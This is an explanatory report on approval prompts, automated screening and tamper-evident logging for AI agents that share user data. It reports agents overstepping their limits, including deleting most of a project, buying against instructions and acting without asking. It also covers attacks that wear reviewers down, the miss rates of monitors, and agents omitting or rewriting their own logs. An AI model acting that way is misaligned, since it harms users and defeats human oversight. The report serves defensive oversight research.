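Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved by default. In interviews, practitioners gave some of the reasons. One complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring".

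Among respondents, 76.6% also said they check more carefully when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. They may well try to do this, but 70.1% also said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with testers missing a clearly dangerous command six times out of seven. The survey and the test involved different people, and the survey's volunteers may have had stronger views on permissions than most. Salerno and colleagues suspect that more people have become careless than admit it.

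Public reports of accidents show where this can lead. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents and files. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for settings that let an agent act without asking.) The paper classed 158 as confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrations of an attack and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

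The user's review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval; in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge; and six involved both. Even a fresh and patient reader could not judge a prompt that leaves out the necessary information. Approving "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it authorises whatever code the file contains, much as permission to send "report.csv" authorised the release of raw invoices.

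An obstructive safeguard can lead to a worse outcome than a mild one if it prompts users to switch it off. One user of the coding tool Cursor switched off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Someone who turns off prompts about files will probably still notice when an important folder disappears. Where the reports show whether the user was aware of the harm, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The cases that were never noticed mostly involved an attacker silently copying passwords or keys. Harmful transfers of personal data are likely to go unnoticed in the same way, because the original stays where it was and nothing looks wrong. A traveller who turns off prompts about transfers may never learn that a diagnosis went to the wrong company.

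The reports cannot show how often this happens, because people publish disasters and not the sessions that went well. A user who has lost a year's work also has reason to blame the tool. Zhong and colleagues infer the motive for automatic approval from the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session, but they did not measure anyone's attention.

### More agents, more prompts

All of these studies involve people supervising an agent's own actions. None measures how attention changes when agents deal with one another, which is likely to produce more prompts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose agents work together, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than people can check. Reviewers start to respond by reflex, then disengage, and over time may lose the knowledge they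 would need to step in. This can go on for a long time before anything visibly fails.

In the trip example, the agents of the airline, the hotel and the insurer might each raise a few questions that need the traveller's approval. Each company would see only its own questions and would have no reason to ask fewer for the sake of the others, but the traveller would get them all. If attention depends on the total, as the fall after 50 prompts suggests, the traveller could leave one of the insurer's few questions unread because the airline had asked too many.

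It is also unclear how long the effect lasts. The testers answered their 50 prompts in a single session, but at three high-risk prompts a day, the traveller would take about 17 days to see as many. A night's sleep or a quiet week might restore some attention. Most of an assistant's alerts will be spread out in this way, and no experiment here compares 50 prompts in one session with 50 over two weeks.

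Attackers could exploit this decline in attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, or to show them harmless-looking summaries that they will accept without checking. A fraudster who controls an insurer's agent could try to wear the traveller down by asking for the travel dates, destination, seat class and a dozen other details, each in a separate message that triggers a prompt, before asking about the heart condition.

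## Sending fewer alerts without missing dangerous transfers

The fraudster's tactic works only if trivial requests reach the traveller as prompts. The number that do depends mostly on how often the screening program flags harmless requests.

Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's 60 daily transfers is harmful, a slightly higher rate than in the earlier examples. Let n be the number of transfers a day, p the share that are harmful, c the share of harmful transfers that the program catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. Then:

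alerts per day = n × [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

precision = p × c ÷ [p × c + (1 − p) × f]

Precision is the share of alerts that point to a real danger.

| Design | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about everything | 60 a day | 0.1% |
| Screening with c = 90%, f = 5% | about 3 a day | 1.8% |
| Screening with c = 90%, f = 0.5% | about one every three days | 15% |

Because harmless transfers are so common, precision depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the share of dangerous transfers caught. Raising c from 90% to 99% in the middle row would lift precision only to 1.9%. OpenAI similarly concluded from training an automated code reviewer that precision matters more for usability than finding every problem, because defences often fail by being impractical.

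Sending fewer alerts stops more harmful transfers only if the traveller refuses a larger share of the harmful ones they are asked about. If they refuse a share h, asking about every transfer stops h of the harmful ones, while asking only about flagged transfers stops c × h, where c is the share of harmful transfers the program flags. With c at 90%, h has to rise by more than a ninth, for example from 17% to 19%, for screening to stop more than asking about everything. If the program blocks what it flags, it stops 90% of harmful transfers however tired the traveller is, but it also blocks harmless ones.

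Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if attention does depend on volume. The imaginary reviewer is always right for the first C reviews, then gets worse with each one:

reliability after l reviews = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, l − C))

A guard program scored 125 actions by coding agents, deliberately weighted towards hard cases, and sent the riskier ones to a reviewer. When the reviewer had capacity for 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the guard sent everything, and 42% if it sent 64% of actions. Turan also hid one malicious action among harmless ones. After 50 harmless requests, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a guard that referred 88% of routine actions, and never against one that referred 26%. The second guard began to fail after about 100 harmless requests. These results depend on an assumed decline in the reviewer's performance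 as the workload grows, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers.

### Standing rules and the pull of "ask"

Yan tested standing rules with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a scripted day in which an assistant sorted an inbox, arranged an airport trip and tidied up afterwards. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were part of the task and 7 were *overreach*, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. For example, the assistant tried to buy a $25 lounge pass, post publicly that the user was travelling and read recent bank transactions.

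The 34 people mentioned earlier approved or refused every action. For another 44, a model let eight actions through and referred ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. The remaining 35 first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five harmless actions fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

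| | Approve every action | Model screens actions | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including set-up | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After adjustment for the order and type of actions, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the screening group, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The time saved by rules was also too small to distinguish from chance.

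The rules failed mainly because most of them put off the decision until a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt and 15 ran under an "allow" rule. A "never" rule for private information would have blocked two cases of overreach and nothing the task needed, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". When the assistant asked to read their private messages, 17 of the 23 agreed. In the group that was asked to approve each action, 12 of 34 agreed.

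Selection could explain part of that gap, since the people most likely to refuse may have chosen "never" and so faced no prompt. But it can't explain the overall result, because about 60% of all overreach went ahead under standing rules, compared with 40% when people approved each action. Perhaps people who had set rules felt that the boundary was already in place. Yan's data can't confirm this, but ratings of control were high in all three groups.

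The experiment also gives little evidence that people judge prompts better when a larger share of them involve overreach. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for people asked to approve everything and 70% for those with a screening model, yet the second group refused slightly less of it. But 18 prompts in a session of about 11 minutes are probably too few to tire anyone, so Yan could not measure how much fewer prompts might reduce fatigue over months. The participants also had no real money or data at stake. Yan added some participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment had ended, but the original random sample showed a similar gap of 25.0 points.

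A traveller who chooses "ask" in a settings menu is agreeing to make good decisions later, perhaps at a busy moment. Yan suggests showing users the prompts a rule would produce before they choose it. Yan also suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. This would be a poor fit for sharing a diagnosis, which would be sent if the user didn't respond.

Narrower rules could make "allow" and "never" easier to choose. Li and colleagues tested ConLeash, the program that limits permissions to chosen files and recipients, on 984 recorded sequences of tool calls. ConLeash let through 98.3% of harmless calls and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded a permission. If those rates held for transfers, the traveller would see about one alert a day, and one in 18 would be real. In 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash caught 278 of 291 calls that crossed a boundary. These figures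 measure how well the program enforces boundaries, but users still have to set those boundaries in the right place.

Rules can also accumulate and overlap. *AC4A*, a permission system for agents, can hold one permission for October's calendar entries and another that also covers them. According to *AC4A* (2026), deleting one may leave the access in place, and the user has to keep track of the overlap. For example, if a traveller withdraws "share my itinerary with hotels", an older rule, "share travel plans", could still allow it.

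### Letting a program decide

Automated screening needs no decisions from the user in advance. The best-documented example is Anthropic's program for Claude Code, which blocked 89% of the planted commands that human testers mostly approved. A fast filter first gives a yes or no, leaning towards blocking. A slower stage reasons through the same information only if the filter flags a command.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together flagged 0.4%. But adding the slower stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases of overreach mentioned earlier. The traveller would get about five alerts a day with the fast filter alone, 1% of them real, and one every three or four days with both stages, 17% of them real.

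In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the program detected the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission to overwrite the project's history. A similar program could easily treat "get me the best quote" as permission to send an insurer the traveller's diagnosis.

The program reads only the user's messages and the agent's actual calls, so the agent cannot persuade it and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach it. In data sharing, the same restriction would let the program read the agent's long reply to the insurer but not the insurer's question, which arrives from outside, so it could not tell that "yes" was enough. This is an inference, since Anthropic built and tested the program for coding.

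Outside tests of Claude Code's screening have had mixed results. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the share of attacks that the screening missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so the 7% figure does not show how often the screening misses such mistakes.

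Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 720 attacks that hid instructions in material the agent read. None succeeded against three Claude models with screening on. But with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own and the test provides little evidence of what screening adds.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an outside test that found a higher miss rate, up to 81%. In that test, 36.8% of actions fell outside the program's scope. Some of these may have been edits inside the project folder, which Anthropic's design allows without screening. Miss rates depend on which dangers are tested, as the gap between 7% and 81% illustrates.

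Evidence from real use is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Among flagged sessions from May and June, Anthropic found serious harm in 2.4% of those with screening and 6.3% of those with manual approval. It counted harm as serious if it was at least about as severe as deleting rows in a company's live database, and the gap held at every severity level it tested. But if Anthropic's safety systems had flagged screened sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rates of flagged harm across all sessions would be equal.

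OpenAI reports a similar drop in prompts to users of its own coding agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a closed area with limited access to files and no network. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone, but a second agent reviewed them instead and refused only seven. The coding agent found a safer route for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

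The reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but Trębacz and colleagues do not say how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. They warn that the reviewer offers no guarantee and that testers sometimes misled it. The sandbox would not help a travel assistant, because every transfer the assistant makes goes outside the sandbox.

### What users give up

Michael and Roesner conclude that commercial agents often force people to choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer that they can barely see or control. A single policy for every user will also fit some people badly. Their example is a rule that lets agents send passport numbers only to recognised airlines. It would obstruct a traveller who uses a specialist booking service, and it would still let an agent share the number of someone who never wants it shared.

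Anthropic lets users describe trusted destinations, forbidden actions and exceptions in ordinary language, which gives back some control, but a model still interprets the descriptions. Li and colleagues object that such judgements are hard to audit and can vary between runs, and would not rely on them alone for dangerous actions. The user also sees mostly refusals, so if a reviewer wrongly lets the diagnosis through, the traveller gets no sign that there was a decision to question.

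Some satisfied customers still limit what screening may approve. For *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's site, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at companies that use auto mode every day. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro checks Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Both endorse the product in Anthropic's publicity, but they still keep control over what is sent to others, the kind of action that most resembles a data transfer.

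The software company Gusto told Vorwerck that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal, and took this as evidence that the program is useful. But false alarms alone could produce that figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a session of 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

This matters more now that screening is reaching people who don't write code. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that screening would become the default in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans, but the safety figures it has published cover only Claude Code.

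Leaving the agent to judge when to ask gives the user still less protection. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios about emails, calendars, files and purchases. Three computer-science students labelled when the agent should act and when it should check. The models chose to act in 20% to 59% of the cases where most of the students would have held back. Whether other people would see the result had almost no effect on the models' choices, which is worrying for an assistant that shares data.

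Every model also asked less often when it carried out a task than when it judged a proposed action, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The students often disagreed with one another, so the exact error rates are uncertain. But with explicit written rules, three of the same models decided correctly at least 97% of the time. A rule such as "Never send health details beyond what the question asks" is therefore likely to work better than "check with me about anything sensitive".

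### One approval for a whole trip

Booking a trip might take 12 transfers that all follow from a single decision. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that an action should need no new approval while it stays within the scope of what the user has agreed to. Louck and colleagues also suggested bundled approvals for A2A. The agent could first explore with limited access, then present a plan and ask for any further access it needs.

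*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a working version in a laboratory where an agent runs chemistry experiments. A scientist sees one card listing the samples the agent may use, the objective, a budget and a fixed method. Once the scientist approves it, the agent works without further sign-off, and a program checks each step against the card. A refused plan stays a draft that the agent can revise.

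A card for the trip could list the airline, the hotel and up to three insurers, with the data each may receive and an end date for the permission. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) goes further and treats the user's task as the approval. Its program works out which operations the task implies, down to the recipient and the amount, and prompts the user about any deviation. The agent can avoid needless prompts by first finding out what vague words refer to, such as which hotel is "the usual one".

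When 12 transfers are bundled into one alert, one careless tap releases all of them, and a reviewer can miss a harmful transfer among 11 harmless ones. Wang and colleagues note that users usually get more information when approving a plan than when approving a single command, which may help explain why Claude Code users reject plans far more often than commands.

Bundles can also let through extra transfers when several agents share the work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a user who wants one item and two agents that each have an allowance to buy it. Both agents stay within their allowance, but the user gets two items. The remedy is a shared reservation that the first purchase uses up. Similarly, two helper agents allowed to send the diagnosis to "one insurer" could each pick a different insurer, and nobody can take back the extra disclosure the way they could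 return a duplicate purchase.

### Digests

A daily digest combines dozens of notifications into one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends notices that users can review when it suits them, but does not measure whether people read them.

If a daily digest lists all 60 of the day's transfers and one transfer in 1,000 is harmful, about one digest in 17 contains a harmful transfer. After opening 16 clean digests, the traveller has little reason to study the next. A shorter digest could show only what changed, such as a company that received data for the first time, or a familiar one that received a new kind. It could also include a few transfers that the screening program allowed with low confidence, so the traveller could see how it handles close cases. But if the program wrongly classified a harmful transfer as ordinary, the traveller would still not learn of it before the evening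 digest.

### Learning from past answers

The assistant could also predict what the traveller would say and ask only when unsure. But the prediction model that Wu and colleagues built would have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share. Separate predictions can also contradict each other. A model might predict "no" for calendar access and "yes" for reading one appointment. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) presents a model that makes narrower permissions depend on the broader ones above them. Its predictions never broke that hierarchy in the paper's tests, but predictions that follow the hierarchy can still be wrong.

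The deeper problem is deciding which past answers the system should learn from. Before their day began, Yan's participants said what the assistant should do in similar situations. They later approved 24 of 56 prompts for actions they had said should never happen, and 17 of the 35 people with standing rules did this at least once. A system that learned from the prompts would treat these people as willing to allow the actions, while one that learned from their earlier answers would refuse. The participants may have changed their minds for good reasons, or they may have approved the prompts without much thought, as Salerno and colleagues suspect of many repeated approvals. A system that learned from careless answers would also ask less often, giving people fewer chances to correct it.

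Yan's proposal is safer because the user confirms the pattern before it takes effect. After the traveller has approved sending their arrival time to five hotels, the assistant could ask once, "Always send your arrival time to hotels you have booked?" It would still ask before messaging anyone else or sharing more than the arrival time.

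## What the transfer log should record, and who should write it

When the assistant asks fewer questions, more transfers go out without the traveller seeing them. If a good screening program raises one alert every three days, about 180 transfers go out between alerts, and the traveller can find them only in the log. The log helps only if each entry contains the information a traveller would want and nobody could have altered or omitted entries.

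### Why a debugging trace is not enough

Agent software often keeps a *trace*, a step-by-step record of everything the agent did during a task, so developers can find out why something failed. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. Thirty-seven clearly described traces or other monitoring, but only two clearly described a way to undo or repair an action, and only one described a way for people to challenge it. One person did most of the classification, and the researchers chose documents with a lot of technical detail. The counts therefore reflect what developers and researchers publish, not how common these features are in products.

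A trace may show that an agent sent a message but not which request justified sending it to that recipient, whether it contained private data, or who could retract it. In the trip example, the trace of the insurance task might include mailbox searches, the full text of the clinic's letter, several drafts and the call that sent one of them. A traveller who wants to know why Northgate has their clinic's name could find that call and still not learn which rule allowed it.

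### What one entry should contain

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) summarises the fields that companies should record under compliance guidance: the agent, the person who authorised the action, the data and its classification, the operation, the result of the policy check, and the time. The guidance also recommends writing the entry when the event happens rather than reconstructing it at the end of the task.

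That list omits the recipient, which a transfer log must record. A draft standard on agent authorisation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet protocols, also omits it. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the draft's seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as who receives an email.

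Suppose the traveller got the good alert about Northgate and chose "Send only 'Yes'". The log entry could read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 23 May, 11:06 |
| From | Travel assistant, acting for the traveller |
| To | Quote agent of Northgate Travel Insurance |
| Data | Health: one-word answer about heart treatment |
| Purpose | To answer Northgate's question and get a quote |
| Authorised by | The traveller's answer to a prompt, under the instruction of 2 May: "Only tell companies what they ask for" |
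| Decision | The screening program referred the draft to the traveller, who shortened and approved it |
| Shown to the traveller | The draft with diagnosis, medicine and clinic; Northgate's question; the instruction of 2 May |
| Earlier steps | 10:42, sent name to Northgate; 11:01, read the clinic's letter |
| Outcome | Delivered at 11:06; quote received at 11:07 |

The authorisation field should record the rule in force when the transfer happened, because the traveller may loosen the rule in June and dispute a May transfer in July. *Mandato* (2026), a system that checks agents' actions against signed permissions, stores a reference to the permission and version it applied.

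The log also needs to record what the traveller saw. In the invoice case, an entry reading "approved by user" would make a reviewer who had seen only an ordinary file name look responsible. Even a copy of the whole screen has limits because, according to Zhao, no record can settle what the approver understood.

The log should also record blocked and refused transfers. They can explain why a quote never arrived, and a dozen refused questions from one insurer may reveal an attempt to wear the traveller down.

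### How a chain of fingerprints reveals later changes

If the assistant's maker keeps the log and can edit it, the log is weak evidence in a dispute with that company. Many designs therefore link the entries with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a different one. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that checks agents' permissions, each fingerprint depends on the one before:

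fingerprint of entry n = hash(fingerprint of entry n − 1, n, contents of entry n)

Suppose that the assistant had sent Northgate the whole diagnosis. The fingerprints here are invented and much shorter than real ones:

| Entry | Contents | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Name to Northgate | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Diagnosis and clinic to Northgate | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | Passport number to the airline | b94a | 2f08 |

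If someone at the company later changes entry 2 to "Yes", its fingerprint becomes, say, 51d3. Entry 3 still contains b94a, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds the break. But the person who made the change can also recalculate entry 3, which then ends in 9ae6. The chain is consistent again, and only someone who kept a copy of 2f08 can tell that the log has changed.

Deleting the latest entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, explains that a valid chain stays valid when its last entries are removed. If the company removes entry 3, the log looks like one that never had a third entry. To detect this, someone outside the company has to keep the latest fingerprint and the number of entries.

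*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) stores fingerprints on a blockchain that the agent's operator does not control, because people would still have to trust the operator if the log were kept inside the operator's systems. A consumer product could do something simpler, such as texting the traveller the latest fingerprint and entry count each evening, which keeps them outside the mailbox that the assistant can use.

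None of this reveals a transfer that the assistant never logged. If it sent the diagnosis and wrote no entry, entries 1 and 3 would still form an unbroken chain. Zhao distinguishes integrity, meaning nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, meaning every event has an entry. A chain can support integrity, but checking completeness requires another record from a different writer.

### Agent, proxy or recipient

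Three parties can write that record, and each has a different view of the transfer:

| Writer | What the record can contain | How a transfer can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or the software that runs it | The message, its purpose and the user's rule | A faulty or hijacked agent omits or misdescribes it |
| A proxy, a program between the agent and the outside world | The exact message, recipient and time | The agent uses a route that avoids the proxy |
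| The recipient | What arrived, when, and the reply | The recipient keeps no record or does not share it |

The agent and its operator have the most context for writing the log, but they are also the least independent. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the code that misbehaves may also be writing the record of its behaviour. The operator can also rewrite the record before the user sees it. Yet Figuera finds that commercial monitoring products all collect their records from the agent or its operator's systems.

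A proxy is more independent if the user controls it. In *AUDAGENT*, Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025) built a monitor that runs on the user's device. It follows data between the user and the agent and between the agent and outside services. It labels sensitive data by type, compares the agent's behaviour with the company's privacy policy and warns the user about possible violations. But it relies on the agent's control program running on the user's device. Meta's Muse runs in the cloud, so a log written by Sentinel, the program that checks its outgoing traffic, would be independent of the agent but not of Meta.

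A second record is most useful when a program compares it with the agent's own. *Hearsay* (2026) keeps a record outside the software that runs the agent, including every request to the model and every reply. One check looks for omissions, which are events in the outside record that the agent's record lacks. The reverse check looks for inventions or rewrites, which are events that only the agent's record contains. Giving a reader the outside record did not improve the reader's answers, so the comparison has to be automatic.

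Zhao illustrates the value of separate writers with an invented firm that claims a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent logs what it sent, an authorisation server logs the permissions that people granted, and a mail gateway logs every email that left. For one email, the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint match in all three records. For another, sent to a press address, the server has no matching permission, but the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, so that log alone would have made the email look approved.

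If the server's log is complete, that one email disproves the claim. Proving the claim would require evidence that the gateway captured every email and that each one had a permission. For a third email, the server has lost its log for the relevant hour, so Zhao's verdict is "undecidable".

A traveller already has outside records of some transfers, such as a card statement or an email provider's delivery records. The health answer goes directly from one agent to another, so Northgate is the only other party sure to have seen it.

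### Receipts signed by the recipient

Figuera proposes that the recipient should give the user a signed receipt. In his protocol, called Sello, the user has two matching keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key can decrypt it. The token that lets the assistant use a service contains the traveller's public key, and the token's issuer signs it so that the assistant cannot substitute another key. If Northgate took part, it would do the following:

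1. Check the signature on the assistant's token.
2. Carry out the request or refuse it.
3. Write a receipt with an identifier for the agent, the type of action, fingerprints of the message and the reply, the result and the time.
4. Encrypt the receipt with the traveller's public key.
5. Sign the encrypted receipt with Northgate's own private key.
6. Send it to a public log, where independent witnesses confirm the log's state so that its operator cannot quietly rewrite it.
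7. Receive proof that the log contains the receipt.

To find the receipts, the traveller's software calculates the token's fingerprint and searches each log it trusts for matching entries. It checks that each receipt names the log that returned it and that the log's proof is valid. It then looks up Northgate's key in a registry, verifies the signature and decrypts the receipt. If any check fails, the software rejects the receipt. A hijacked assistant could delete its own log but could not forge Northgate's signature.

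Creating a receipt takes little computation. On a laptop with a simulated public log, it took about 0.45 milliseconds, and the encrypted, signed receipt took up 467 bytes. The time does not include the delay of sending the receipt to a real log.

A receipt contains only a fingerprint of the message, so the traveller can't read the message from it. If the assistant logged a plain "Yes", the traveller can calculate the fingerprint of that message and compare it with the one on the receipt. A mismatch would show that the two records disagree, but not what Northgate received.

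If an agent sends data to a service outside the scheme, there is no receipt, and the user cannot distinguish that agent from one that sent nothing. Figuera suggests that selected services could issue receipts at regular intervals, so that a missing receipt would be suspicious, but has not built this. The recipient could also collude with the agent's operator and sign a false receipt. Receipts also cover only the first transfer of the data.

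Sello does not guarantee that a user will receive every receipt. A log operator could return 10 receipts when 20 exist, and all 10 would pass every check. The user could guard against this by downloading the whole log or by using several logs that hold the same receipts. Losing the private key would make all past receipts unreadable.

The public log also exposes which service signed each receipt, so a receipt signed by a cardiology clinic reveals that somebody's agent contacted the clinic. Anyone with a copy of the assistant's token can find all the receipts linked to that token.

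The largest obstacle is that no service issues these receipts. Figuera acknowledges this was still true in 2026, and that services have no incentive to start. He suggests this could change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only with participating services, or if customers paid more for receipts. An insurer that receives more health data than it asked for has another reason to decline, because its signature would be evidence that it had the data.

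### When each company has part of the record

Accurate records may not settle a dispute. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), an article in Fortune, describes someone who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer's record shows an order from the customer's account, the agent provider's record shows the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's record shows the charge, but nothing connects the charge to the task.

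The retailer had no reason to refuse the order. The agent may have presented a token that the customer had approved weeks earlier and that still allowed purchases, and the instruction for this task never left the agent provider's systems.

Luitel proposes that the provider turn the user's instruction into limits that other companies can check, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and that the user approve them. The provider then signs a record that ties the user, the agent and the limits to a random task number. Every company involved stores that number, and the retailer checks the limits before completing a sale. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require agents to keep records but would not expressly require this link between companies.

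Luitel notes that even a random shared number can connect a person's activity across services, and recommends that it be short-lived and visible only to the companies in the task. In the trip example, the airline, the hotel and the insurer would still see the number and could use it to combine what they know about the traveller. A safer design might give each company a different number and keep the list that matches them in the traveller's own log.

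Payment standards now provide part of the link between a user's permission and an agent's actions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses *mandates*, signed statements of what the user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* explains how they work when the user is absent. The traveller might approve a hotel limit of $200 a night on a screen that no AI model controls. When the assistant later finds a room, it signs one mandate for that exact booking and another for the payment. The hotel checks the booking against the traveller's limits before completing it, and the companies return receipts for both mandates. A fingerprint of the booking links the two mandates, so in a dispute the mandates and receipts show what the traveller authorised and what each company saw.

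Under these rules, the retailer would have refused to sell the shirt without a mandate. But the agent drafts the mandates, so if it had misunderstood the instruction, the customer would have had to notice the mistake when signing. AP2 also leaves open how long companies must keep the evidence, how a user can retrieve it and how one shopping agent can delegate a mandate to another.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent links the customer's identity, instructions and the outcome of the purchase in one record, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Kaushik, the chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, describes Verifiable Intent and AP2 as complementary. AP2 defines how a user gives consent, and Verifiable Intent turns that consent into evidence. The FIDO Alliance (2026) is using both as starting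 points for common standards.

Instructions that cover several purchases need a shared running total. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent that is allowed to spend up to $300 a month on groceries. If three purchases come to $210, a fourth for $100 breaks the limit, even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo (2026), which manages technical standards for card payments, has drafted "Intent Services", which companies could use to register and look up a customer's instructions before, during and after a payment.

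American Express released a similar framework in October. The customer approves the instructions, and the system creates an identifier and a token that companies can use to check later steps against them. ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026) reports that the framework has no live integrations yet. American Express's planned protection against agents' mistakes may exclude instructions that nobody can verify, such as "best" or "really nice". "Get me the best quote" would have the same problem.

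Standards for consumer agents are at an early stage. Luitel notes that NIST, the US standards agency, initially planned to study only agents that work inside organisations. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST has since decided to include consumer agents, but it has not been settled which evidence to require or when.

The payment standards also do little for the data shared during a purchase. The hotel booking would leave signed mandates and receipts, but the only record of the health answer would be whatever the assistant and Northgate chose to log. A similar mandate for data could list the recipient and the permitted categories, though AP2 does not define one. The Legal Context Protocol comes somewhat closer, since it records the terms an agent accepts before a purchase and holds higher-risk choices for a person's approval, according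 to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026). If Northgate's terms allow it to share health answers with an underwriter, a link to those terms in the log would at least warn the traveller about the onward transfer.

### Keeping the log from becoming a leak

At 60 transfers a day, a year's log has about 22,000 entries. If it contains every message in full, it holds the traveller's passport number, card details, diagnosis and home address in one place, along with a list of who received each. Anyone who breaks into it gets more than any single recipient did. Shi and DiFranzo warn that detailed logs can expose users' private records to developers and auditors who do not need them.

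The log can store categories instead, such as "health: one-word answer". The traveller can then see which companies have health data. But the program that assigns the categories can miss or mislabel data. The model in PrivWeb, the browser add-on, detected only about three quarters of the personal data on web pages. If a program labels the long reply to Northgate "travel details" and keeps nothing else, the traveller can't discover the mistake. A category also won't settle a dispute with Northgate about what the traveller disclosed.

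One solution is to log the category and a fingerprint, and keep an encrypted copy of the message elsewhere for a limited time. *Mandato* replaces sensitive values with fingerprints, so someone can later reveal one value and prove it is the original without the log holding them all.

A plain fingerprint can still reveal the data. Anyone can calculate the fingerprint of "Yes" and compare it with the one in the log, and a computer can try all one billion nine-digit passport numbers within minutes. AP2 guards against such guessing by requiring shops to sign each checkout with a method that adds randomness. A transfer log could add a long random number to each message before calculating its fingerprint, and keep that number with the encrypted copy.

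Deleting old entries would normally break a chain of fingerprints. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by calculating the chain from fingerprints of the contents rather than from the encrypted contents. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents, keeps the rest of the entry and records the erasure in the chain. The traveller can then no longer read what went to Northgate but can still prove that a transfer took place.

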